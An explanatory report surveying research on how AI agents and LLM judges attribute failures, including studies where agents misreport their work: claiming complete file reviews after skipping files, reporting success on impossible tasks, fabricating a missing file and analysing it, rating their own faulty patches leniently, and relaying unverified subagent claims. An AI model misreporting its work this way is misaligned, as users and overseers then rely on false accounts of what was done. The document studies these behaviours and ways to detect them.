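A later party may also have had a duty to catch the mistake. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* attributes the failure to a checker that missed an error of the kind it was supposed to find, because the job could still have succeeded until then. Under this rule, the checker is responsible for the wrong museum total, whereas under the Who&When rule the searcher is.

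Both answers are reasonable, because the searcher introduced the error and the checker was there to catch such errors. A company that wanted to prevent a repeat would improve both agents. But a model that named the checker would get no credit under one scoring rule and full credit under the other, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

The rule about duties also has a drawback. If a checker takes the blame for everything it fails to catch, a team can make its other members look faultless by adding a weak checker at the end. People don't usually assign blame this way. An editor who misses a false claim in an article is at fault, but so is the reporter who invented it.

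### How much experts disagree

In, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, went further and dropped the assumption that each failure has one right answer. They gave 289 failure logs to three experts, who worked separately and marked every step that they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked:

- all three marked 16.2%
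- exactly two marked 27.8%
- only one marked 56.1%

Some of this disagreement is about what the AI agents should have done. One expert may think the team should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting by writing code, so they will place the first mistake at different steps. But when only one expert marks a step as a mistake, that doesn't always reflect a reasonable view. Some of these marks may be slips, and an expert who marks steps freely will mark many that nobody else does.

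A study by In and colleagues scored models on a ranking of the steps in a log instead of on a single culprit. The researchers ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model had blamed them, and compared that ranking with one based on how many experts had marked each step. A perfect match scores 1, and steps near the top of the ranking count most. On the short logs of automatically assembled teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 and a random ranking scored 0.31. On the longer Magentic-One logs, Claude scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13.

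They conclude that models only seemed bad at failure attribution because earlier tests counted only one answer as right. This is partly convincing. If experts disagree this much, a model that names a step some of them would choose should not count as simply wrong. But a ranking score and an accuracy figure measure different things, so a good result on one doesn't refute a poor result on the other. The scores on long logs could also be much higher. DCFA and ASCon greatly raised accuracy on the old single-answer test, which would be hard to explain if the answer key were mostly arbitrary.

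The study's practical advice is better supported than its diagnosis. Combining models from different companies worked better than running one model several times. On the Magentic-One logs, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open OpenAI model scored 0.50 together, while none scored above 0.44 alone. Answers varied more between models than between repeated runs of one model. A reviewer could use two or three models, start with the steps that all of them flag, and treat the other flagged steps as leads.

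### Accusations in real coding sessions

All these logs come from test questions, with no user present to object. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 20,574 real sessions in which developers used AI coding agents on 1,639 public projects, either in a code editor or from the command line. The developers chose to make these logs public, so the sessions may not be typical.

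Tang and colleagues defined "misalignment" as a breakdown between the developer and the AI agent that the developer visibly objected to or corrected. They had GPT-5.4 read each session and record every breakdown it found, with quotations as evidence. They instructed it to record only what was directly observable and to leave out doubtful cases.

GPT-5.4 produced 29,896 records, many of which were unfounded. Tang and colleagues read 100 by hand and found two recurring faults. GPT-5.4 sometimes criticised the AI agent for something the developer had never complained about, and sometimes blamed the agent on the basis of facts that weren't in the log. So they had GPT-5.4 recheck every record, looking only at whether the quotations supported each accusation. It kept 16,118 records (54%) and rejected the rest.

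| Reason for rejection | Share of rejected records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer had not objected, or the evidence didn't fit** | **42.28%** | **5,830** |
| The agent supposedly misread the developer's intention, but no correction followed | 19.60% | 2,700 |
| The agent did something unrequested, but nobody minded | 14.97% | 2,060 |
| The agent's style of working was supposedly poor, but nobody said so | 4.25% | 590 |
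| The quotations contradicted the accusation | 3.46% | 480 |
| **The log didn't contain the necessary facts** | **57.72%** | **7,950** |
| The agent supposedly failed to act, but its actions might lie outside the log | 35.68% | 4,920 |
| The session ended before the agent could finish | 12.96% | 1,790 |
| The accusation depended on unseen facts about the project | 8.70% | 1,200 |
| The model mistook a mark left by shortening the log for the agent's behavior | 0.38% | 50 |

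In the largest group, GPT-5.4 accused the AI agent of not doing what it was asked to do, or what it said it had done. Many coding tools show commands and file edits in a separate panel and leave them out of the exported chat. In such a log, an agent writes "I'll update the file now" and the next entry is the developer's next message. GPT-5.4 concluded that the agent never updated the file. It made about 4,900 of these accusations, roughly one in six of all the records it wrote.

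The rejections show that GPT-5.4 made the accusations without adequate evidence, but they don't prove that the accusations were false. Some of those AI agents may really have done nothing, and a log that doesn't show any actions by them isn't enough to tell.

GPT-5.4 also did the second check, so it might have missed the same errors as the first. To test it, Tang and colleagues had two experts read 200 of the surviving records, and the experts judged 93% of them genuine. The researchers also removed the list of eight reasons from the check's instructions, and GPT-5.4 then kept 74% of the records in a sample instead of 56%. They read 30 of the extra records and found that 27 were not valid. The list of specific mistakes had therefore caught many unfounded accusations that a general instruction to stick to the evidence had not prevented.

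Here a later step removed many poorly supported accusations using the same model and no extra information, which is relevant to the worry that later steps don't correct a model's mistaken attributions. The step could do this because the record itself showed that the quotations didn't support the claims. If a model had confused the developer with the AI agent and quoted a line that seemed to fit, the same check might not have caught the error.

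### What the surviving records contain

The most common problem in the surviving records was an AI agent breaking an explicit instruction (38%). In 27% the agent had misread what the developer wanted, in 23% it had misreported its own work, and in 18% it had written faulty code. A record could be counted under more than one problem. Most of the damage was to people's time and trust. Only 11 records described hard-to-undo damage to a system. In one, an AI agent changed a login system's settings, which the developer said destroyed existing users' data.

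The records are less informative about who was responsible. GPT-5.4 attributed 15% of the breakdowns to unclear instructions, which suggests that the developer shared responsibility for them. For another 27%, it answered that the log didn't show the cause. People and models both found it easier to say what had gone wrong than why. When two experts assigned causes to 100 records, they agreed only 65% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched their eventual consensus 72% of the time.

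The study's definition of a breakdown also affects who appears to be at fault. A breakdown counts only if the developer objected, so the records leave out mistakes that developers quietly fixed or never noticed. They may also include cases where the developer was wrong to object. An objection is good evidence that the interaction went badly, but weaker evidence that the AI agent was to blame.

### Judging from a partial transcript

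A missing action is sometimes good evidence that a party did nothing. It depends on whether the log would have recorded the action. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone reads the log, that the AI agent skipped a job, and let *r* be the probability that the log records an action if it happens. If the log shows no trace of the job, the probability that the agent skipped it is:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

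Suppose AI agents skip 10% of jobs of this kind, so *p* is 0.1.

| Chance that the log records an action (*r*) | Probability that the agent skipped the job, given no trace of it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

If a log captures 99% of actions, the absence of a file edit is strong evidence that no edit was made, but it is no evidence in a chat export that never includes file edits. GPT-5.4 seems to have treated the coding sessions as nearly complete logs, when many were closer to chat exports.

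The invented database incident could mislead a reviewer in the same way. The delete command is in the subagent's conversation, so a reviewer who saw only the AI agent's conversation might accuse the subagent of claiming work it never did. The company would then investigate the subagent's honesty instead of the mislabelled file.

An LLM judge needs a description of what its log leaves out. The prompt can list the kinds of event that the log records, require a quotation for every accusation, and allow the answer "this log cannot settle it". If the judge gives that answer, the next step is to fetch the missing part of the log. A person who knows that the subagent's conversation exists, for example, can open it. Wang and colleagues recommend that tools like theirs assist human analysis of a failure, not replace it, when the stakes are high.

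## How a model's position changes whom it blames

A model that reviews another system's log had no part in the events. But AI agents also review their own work, for example when a developer asks a coding agent to check a change it has just written. A fair reviewer would give the same verdict on the same record whether or not the work was its own.

### One record, two positions

To test whether a model's position affects whom it blames, researchers have it judge the same action twice, changing only its position. It judges once as the party that acted and once as an outsider. In the invented database incident, the company could ask the AI agent what went wrong at the end of its conversation, then paste the transcript into a new conversation and ask the same model again. If the model blames the mislabelled file the first time and the AI agent the second time, its position may have changed the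 verdict. The change could also be chance, since models don't always answer the same question in the same way. Researchers therefore use many cases and count the changes in each direction.

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own behavior by circumstances and other people's by character. For example, a driver who arrives late to work would blame the traffic, while colleagues would blame laziness. This is called the actor–observer asymmetry. In 2006, Bertram Malle combined 173 studies and found that the average difference was close to zero, although the asymmetry did appear when people explained bad outcomes.

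### Two hundred ambiguous failures

*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for the asymmetry using 200 short logs of failed jobs. GPT-5.1 wrote the logs, with instructions to leave the cause open to debate. Half involve a human user and an AI agent, and half involve two AI agents. In one log, an AI agent asks another to "clean up the code" without explaining what that means. The second agent doesn't ask, and deletes 12 lines that it takes to be unused.

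Each model judged every log twice, once as the actor (told in the prompt that it had done the work itself) and once as the observer (told that it was reviewing someone else's work). Each time, it had to attribute the failure either to the AI agent that did the work or to something outside that agent, such as a vague request. In the table, "usual" means that the model blamed outside circumstances when it was the actor and the AI agent when it was the observer. "Reverse" means the opposite.

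| Model | With a human user: usual | With a human user: reverse | Between AI agents: usual | Between AI agents: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 23% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 1% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 1% | 23% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 2% | 31% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B | 18% | 3% | 25% | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 4% | 29% | 3% |

Verdicts changed in the usual direction more than three times as often as in the opposite direction in every comparison except GPT-5's on logs between AI agents. If the changes had been random, the two directions would have been about equally common.

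GPT-5.1's 5% asymmetry may not reflect fairness, because it blamed the AI agent from both positions in 94% of the logs with a human user. A model that always blamed the AI agent, without reading the log, would never change its verdict. On logs between AI agents, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent that did the work from both positions only 42% of the time, and its asymmetry rose to 23%. It therefore seems reluctant to blame human users in particular. The logs may also contribute to this pattern, because the instructions for writing them asked for a valid request from the user and a confident AI agent that misses the point, which arguably puts the agent more at fault.

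For the logs with a human user, the two prompts differed in the model's role as well as in who had done the work. One described the model as a helpful assistant and the other as a quality reviewer. A reviewer's job is to look for faults, so a model might blame the AI agent more in that role even if the work were its own. A third prompt, in which a reviewer checks its own work, would help separate the effect of the role from the effect of having done the work.

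A model's position can matter even when there is no reviewer role. In an experiment in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o gave moral dilemmas an average score of 3.30 when it answered as the narrator, 2.72 as an outsider, and 1.82 as the narrator's opponent. Llama 4 Maverick's score as an outsider also fell between its scores for the two sides.

Models in the actor's position don't always deflect blame. In the risky game that Okada and colleagues used, AI agents took more responsibility for a shared outcome when they had made a riskier choice than their partner. This tendency was weaker after a loss than after a win, the opposite of the pattern in people.

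### What a changed verdict can prove

If each log has one right answer, a model that gives two different verdicts on a log must be wrong at least once. So the share of its verdicts that are wrong is at least half the share of logs on which it changes its verdict. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict on 26% of the logs between AI agents, so at least 13% of its verdicts on them would be wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because a model can also give the same wrong verdict twice.

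But GPT-5.1 wrote these logs to have no single right answer. If the request and the AI agent are equally at fault for a failure, neither verdict is clearly wrong, and the model's position has only broken a tie. That is still a problem for a company, which would get a different answer depending on whether it asked the model as actor or as observer. Researchers need cases with a known cause to tell whether the actor is too lenient or the observer too harsh.

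### Training a model to question its first reaction

Li, Wu and colleagues built such cases from two-stage jobs, with one set using financial reports and the other using database queries. The first stage retrieves evidence, such as passages from a report, and the second uses it to answer a question. If the first stage misses necessary evidence, the failure is outside the control of the AI agent in the second stage. If the evidence is complete and the answer is still wrong, that agent is at fault. There are also cases where the answer is right and nobody is at fault.

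They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to reason in three steps. They call the method ReTAS, short for "Reasoning via Thesis-Antithesis-Synthesis".

1. The model states its first reaction. As the actor it might complain that the evidence is incomplete, and as a reviewer it might call the answer careless.
2. It checks that reaction against the evidence.
3. It settles on a cause and on what to do next, which is to search for more evidence, revise the answer or confirm it.

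GPT-5.1 wrote examples of this reasoning from both positions, with both ending at the same correct cause. Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate the examples. It then practised on its own, and the training favored attempts with a high score:

*R* = *R*(format) + 2*R*(cause) + 4*R*(answer)

The score's three terms reward a model for following the three steps, naming the right cause and answering the original question correctly. No term separately rewards agreement between positions, but a model that finds the right cause from both positions will also be consistent.

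| Qwen3-4B | Finance: right cause | Finance: usual asymmetry | Database: right cause | Database: usual asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to judge from both positions | 50% | 23% | 35% | 22% |
| Prompted to use the three steps | 58% | 14% | 46% | 16% |
| Trained with ReTAS | 71% | 5% | 61% | 10% |

The training also reduced the usual asymmetry on the ambiguous logs. On those between AI agents, a model trained only on the finance cases showed the asymmetry 11% of the time, compared with 29% for Qwen3-4B without the training.

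The database results are weaker than they look. In 672 of the 1,034 cases, the answer was right and nobody was at fault. If the accuracy figure covers all the cases, a model that always answered "no fault" would score 65%, which is higher than ReTAS. The trained model still changed its verdict when its position changed in 22% of the database cases, counting changes in any direction. Imitation alone had already reached 61% accuracy on these cases, so practice added almost nothing. Practice helped more on the finance cases, where it raised accuracy from 68% to 71% and lowered the asymmetry from 12% to 5%.

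The study gives one combined accuracy figure for both positions, so it doesn't show whether the actor or the reviewer was right more often, even though the cause of each case is known.

### Rating one's own code

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, ran a test that does give a direction. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to judge an action more favorably when the conversation implies that the model took it. They gave models real software problems from a collection called SWE-Bench and asked for a patch, a change to the code that should fix the problem. Automatic tests determined whether each patch worked. The model then rated how likely its own patch was to be correct, in one of three formats:

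- **New conversation.** The patch appears in a user turn, as a proposal from an unnamed source.
- **Previous turn.** The patch appears in the model's own turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn.** The model writes the patch and rates it in a single response.

The researchers scored each rater by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect rater scores 1 and a rater that guesses scores 0.5.

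For example, suppose a model rates three working patches 9, 8 and 6, and three broken ones 5, 4 and 3. Each working patch can be paired with each broken one, and the working patch has the higher rating in all nine pairs, so the AUROC is 1. If the model raises the broken patch rated 5 to a 7, that patch ranks above the working patch rated 6. Eight of the nine pairs are still in the right order, so the AUROC falls to 8/9, or about 0.89. If the model had instead added one point to every rating, the order would not have changed and the AUROC would still be 1.

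In the experiment, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Raising every patch's rating equally would have left it at 0.99, so the model must have raised some ratings more than others, and it mostly raised those of broken patches. In this test, therefore, the verdicts from the actor's position were less accurate, which the ambiguous logs could not have shown.

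These figures come from a single comparison. Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in all the models they studied, but not on every task. Each test was also short, with one patch and one rating. A coding agent that has worked on a project for hours might favor its own work more, or might be unable to tell which parts it wrote.

### Why the model's own turn matters

Telling a model "you wrote this" affected its risk ratings much less than putting the work in its own turn. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in a new conversation and varied what the prompt said about the author. One version named the rating model, another named a different model, and a third named nobody. Each model's average ratings across these versions were usually within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Ratings fell much further when the patch was in the model's own turn and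 the model had really written it.

One possible reason is that a model normally identifies its own words by the label on the turn, while a sentence in the user's message is only a claim. Li and colleagues, the group behind the earlier authorship experiments and not ReTAS, also moved a message from a user turn to the model's own turn and measured how much this changed the model's predictions of the next word. In models that could recognise their own messages, changing an ordinary word earlier in the conversation had a typical effect only 8% as large. (A model that has mistaken its own message for the user's might therefore judge it as an outsider would.)

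The label can't fully explain the bias. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch in the rater's own turn, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The rater also rated its own patches accurately in a new conversation. The coding bias appeared mainly when the rater had written the patch and saw it in its own turn, so the model probably recognises something in the code as well as the label. Khullar and colleagues compare this to people who stick with a failing plan because they started it, but did not identify the mechanism.

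A related experiment suggests that a model's position alone can change how it treats an error, even when nobody asks for a rating. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models respond to the same error in a user's message and in their own output. Most models corrected the error more often when it was in the user's message. This "blind spot" measured 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that it averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced that average by 89.3%.

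So the models could correct most of these errors but did not start doing so. *Self-Correction Bench* links this to training text with few examples of writers correcting themselves. In ReTAS's examples, the step that checks the first reaction has to open with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Hold on". Some of ReTAS's improvement might therefore come from those words and not from considering the opposite position. Li, Wu and colleagues did not test this.

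### Other reasons for a favorable verdict

A model may rate its own work highly for reasons that have nothing to do with its position. To separate them, researchers have to change one thing at a time:

| Possible reason | Keep the same | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The work is in the rater's own turn | The rater and the work | The turn that contains the work |
| The prompt says the rater wrote it | The rater, the work and the turn | The stated author |
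| The rater prefers its own style or content | The work and the turn | The rater |
| The rater has more information | The rater, the work and the turn | The available evidence |

Self-preference is a model's preference for its own style or content. It is easy to confuse with good judgment, because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early tests for this confusion, since a model that beats a much weaker rival every time should prefer its own answers every time. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing how different models rank the same medical answer. Every model ranked its own answers higher than outside models did, even a Qwen model whose answers almost never came first. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

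Models may not favor their own work when it has no personal style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 and then rated the picks. The models had not written any of the ingredients, so the picks had no personal wording. Without labels showing whose picks they were, the models did not favor their own overall, after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the picks and the strictness of each rater. This result excludes two models that hardly distinguished between picks. On every criterion, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores.

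The same picks scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when labeled "your own selection" than when labeled "another language model", whether or not the first label was true. For research proposals, the first label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered ratings of feasibility. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a smaller effect on transcripts of bad behavior, which Mythos 5.1 graded 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when the prompt named Claude as the author instead of another company's model.

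These results are more consistent with those of Khullar and colleagues than they may seem. A half-point spread on a ten-point scale is compatible with an effect as small as the ones on proposals and transcripts. The effect on story ingredients was somewhat larger, perhaps because no right answer constrains the ratings. Stating who the author is therefore seems to affect ratings a little, and most where the judgment is subjective.

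If the reviewer's log leaves out a check that the AI agent made, the agent is right to judge itself less harshly than the reviewer does. That gap comes from a difference in information, not a bias, so a fair test has to give both positions the same record. The model's hidden reasoning is unlikely to explain the results on code, because the bias also appeared after the researchers had removed that reasoning from the conversation.

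### Where to ask for the verdict

Khullar and colleagues point out that developers can avoid much of the bias by moving the work into a new conversation before asking the model to rate it. This takes more compute, because the model has to process the text again. Developers who skip this step may not notice the problem if they test the rater on other models' code, where it would score 0.99 in every format.

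An outsider's verdict can be wrong, as the unfounded accusations against coding agents showed, and a new conversation can lack facts that only the original one contains. In the database incident, the company could first ask the AI agent, in the original conversation, what instruction it gave the subagent and what it received back. The company could then check those answers against the full transcript and ask for the verdict in a new conversation that includes the confirmed facts.

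## AI agents' reports of their own actions

When an AI agent finishes a job, it usually writes the user a short report. The full transcript may contain hundreds of commands, so many users read only the report. If a company asks an AI agent what it told its subagent, the answer is also a report of the agent's own actions, and the company needs to know how much to trust it.

### What makes a report accurate

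The report "I deleted the old records from the test database" has a doer, an action, an object and a result. It is accurate if all four are right and the transcript supports it.

An AI agent's report of its own actions needs to be both true and supported by the transcript. An agent that writes "all the tests pass" without running them might be right by luck. In the invented database incident, the subagent had some grounds for reporting that it had cleaned up the test database, since the configuration file gave that address for testing, but the report was false.

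A report can also mislead by leaving something out. The examples in this table are variations on the database incident:

| Error | What the report says | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Action never taken | "I made a backup first." | Nobody made a backup. |
| Action left out | "I deleted the old records." | The AI agent also switched off the error alerts. |
| Wrong doer | "I ran the delete command." | The subagent ran it. |
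| Wrong object | "The test database is now empty." | The command emptied the production database. |
| Wrong outcome | "The deletion succeeded." | The command returned an error. |

An AI agent that invents a user's instruction and then cites it also names the wrong doer.

An AI agent overclaims when it reports work that its transcript shows it did not do. Overclaims are easier to study than most other errors because a program can check whether a command appears in a transcript, while deciding whether an omission matters takes judgment. Inaccurate reports also occur outside the laboratory, including in the real coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied.

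### Reviews that skipped files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on OverclaimBench, their set of five reviewing jobs. They planted defects in the files to measure the quality of each review too.

| Job | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers. |
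| Review a company's infrastructure | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm triggers no response. |
| Decide whether payments software is ready for release | 221 | 4 | A permission check covers only the first account in a batch. |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A step in a proof is wrong. |
| Plan a software team's next few weeks of work | 519 | 3 | A backup job fails but reports success. |

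The AI agents could have finished every job they accepted. All their tools worked, and even the largest set of files filled only 76% of the smallest context window. The prompts did not pressure the agents to claim success, and included a request to explain how they had scoped the review. Eight commercial models ran in their companies' own coding tools, and four downloadable models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

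The researchers determined which files an AI agent had read by listing the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. They counted a file as "touched" if any of those lines appeared in a tool result that the agent or one of its subagents received. Opening the file, searching it or printing many files at once could all count, but seeing only the file's name in a list did not.

This measure counts a whole 300-line file as touched even if a search for "password" returns only one line of it. In 17.8% of the runs where the AI agent touched every file, it had read less than half of the lines. An agent could therefore falsely claim to have read every file in full without the researchers counting it as an overclaim.

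An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each report with the list of untouched files and decided whether the report disclosed that files had been left untouched, failed to mention it or claimed a complete review. The judge did not have to work out from the transcript what the AI agent had done, which judges often get wrong.

The AI agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Of those 774 incomplete reviews, 52.8% came with a claim to be complete and 27.5% with no mention of the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, which gives a total of 80.4%. The last three columns of the table cover only the incomplete reviews:

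| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
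| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |

Grok-4.6 looks like the most honest model if only false claims count, but Opus 5 does if failing to mention gaps in the review counts too. It makes sense to count both, because a user who reads a confident summary that mentions no gaps will probably assume the review was complete.

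The 80.4% includes some small errors, such as an agent missing one file out of 519 and then writing "I reviewed all the documents". But AI agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

The figure also does not show how agents behave in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler jobs did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the test harder for Anthropic's models than for others.

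### What the false claims concealed

AI agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at 1.8 times the rate of those that touched every file:

| Report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| The AI agent touched every file | 32.4% |
| It skipped files and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| It skipped files and admitted it | 76.8% |

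Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. An agent that had read all the lines needed to spot a defect reported it 83.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it hadn't. Making a false claim doesn't cause an agent to miss defects, since the agents that admitted a gap missed the most. The mix of jobs also affects these figures, because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot.

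If the AI agent reports that the review is complete without mentioning the 40 files it skipped, the user will probably release the software. A user who knew about the skipped files could send the agent back to read them.

A model can also misreport a file it has read. In a follow-up test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve the proof. In the runs where it did, its report presented a corrected version of the step as if that were in the file. The reports also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model made an error about the object of its action, the proof, by describing the version it would expect to find.

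Some of the models in OverclaimBench already have successors. OpenAI followed GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes the new model as more capable but better at avoiding monitoring. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less likely than its earlier models to falsely claim to have completed a task. Both findings come from other tests, so neither shows how the newer models would do on long file reviews.

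### Claims that pass through a subagent

Some AI agents in these runs delegated part of the reading to subagents. To test the effect, Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.6. They required subagents in half of these reviews and forbade them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
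| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| All reviews with a misleading report | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation improved the reviews and made misleading reports less likely overall. But when a review was still incomplete, the user was even less likely to find out. Among incomplete reviews, explicit claims of a complete review fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, while failures to mention the gap roughly doubled.

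This doesn't necessarily mean that delegation makes AI agents less honest. The 195 reviews that stayed incomplete may have had gaps that were harder to notice, such as two files that one of five subagents skipped. In addition, the rise in misleading reports came from the Claude models, while the GPT models misled in at least 90% of their incomplete reviews with or without subagents.

Another possible reason is that the parent agent does not know about the gap, because it normally sees only a subagent's final message. If a subagent falsely reports that it has reviewed its whole folder, the parent can repeat this to the user in good faith, since nothing in the parent's own conversation contradicts it. The parent's mistake is to present the subagent's claim as something the parent has checked.

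Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, includes a warning from another model, Claude Mythos 5, that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic had asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the card with the company's internal records, and Mythos 5 criticised the draft for omitting this problem. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to study how its models work with subagents. The card doesn't report how often Opus 5 passes on unverified claims.

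A parent agent could reduce the problem by asking each subagent to list the files it opened and quote a line from each, then checking a few of the quotations. This takes much less work than rereading all the files.

### Reports on jobs that could not succeed

An AI agent could honestly complete the tasks in OverclaimBench. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents report when they can't complete a task. It gave 11 models 200 tasks with a built-in obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file.

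They call a false report of success "agentic upward deception", after employees who hide bad news from their bosses. Let Φ be 1 for success and 0 for failure, judged either from the final report *R* or from the transcript τ, given the user's goal *g*. Upward deception occurs when:

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(τ, *g*)

The report indicates success, but the transcript shows failure. Despite the word "deception", the formula does not include what the AI agent knew or intended.

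| Obstacle | False report | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken. | Gives an answer without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer. | Gives an answer without mentioning this | 76.4% | 55% and 90% |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is readable. | Uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% and 90% |
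| There is no tool for downloading the file. | Doesn't mention that the download failed | 72.0% | 30% and 97.5% |
| The file doesn't exist. | Doesn't mention that the download failed | 60.7% | 0% and 82.5% |

In the two download tasks, some AI agents wrote a file themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were the real one. This happened in 22% of the tasks without a download tool and 45% of those where the file didn't exist. Guo and colleagues excluded cases where the file or the report contained any hint that the content was made up.

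The required answer format explains some of these results. Many of the file-reading tasks called for a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room for "I couldn't open the file". When the researchers removed this requirement for three of the models, false reports fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5 and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. A company that makes its AI agents answer in a fixed format should therefore include a field for reporting problems.

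Telling the same three models not to guess and to report anything unusual also reduced false reports, from 64% to 25% for the DeepSeek model, from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5 and from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2.

Newer models have superseded all 11 in the study, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI agents in late 2026. The finding that a model can reliably report one kind of failure but not another may hold for longer. GPT-5 always reported the problem when the file didn't exist, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's work on deception, but it failed to mention a broken reading tool 62.5% of the time.

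### Internal signals of a false report

If a model's internal activity differs when its report is false, a company could catch false reports without reading the transcript. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, looked for such a difference in three small downloadable models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B. They used the unsolvable tasks from Guo and colleagues and added similar ones that the AI agents could complete. This gave them 3,210 runs:

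- 1,431 in which the AI agent completed the task and reported success
- 839 in which it failed and reported the failure
- 940 in which it failed and gave a false report of success

They recorded the activity of every hidden layer at each step of a run. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier of internal activity, to use one layer's activity to estimate the risk of a false report. They chose the layer by testing the candidates on a separate set of runs. The probe's input combined the layer's activity at the first step, its average activity over the two or three steps before the report, and its activity just before the model wrote the report.

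The probe's AUROC for ranking false reports above accurate ones was between 0.91 and 0.93. LLM judges that could read the files and the transcript scored 0.84 at best. The probe's risk scores were already higher in runs that ended in false reports before the AI agent wrote its report, so a company could step in during the run.

The probe may be detecting whether a task was solvable rather than whether a report was false. Every false report came from an unsolvable task, while 63% of the accurate ones came from solvable tasks. A probe that could only tell whether a task was solvable would score a false report above those 63% every time and above the other 37% half the time, for an AUROC of 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.82.

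The real scores are higher, so the probe must have detected something more. Even if it separated the solvable tasks perfectly, it would still have to rank a false report above an honest report of failure about 75% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, to reach its score. (This assumes that the test runs had the same mix as the full set.)

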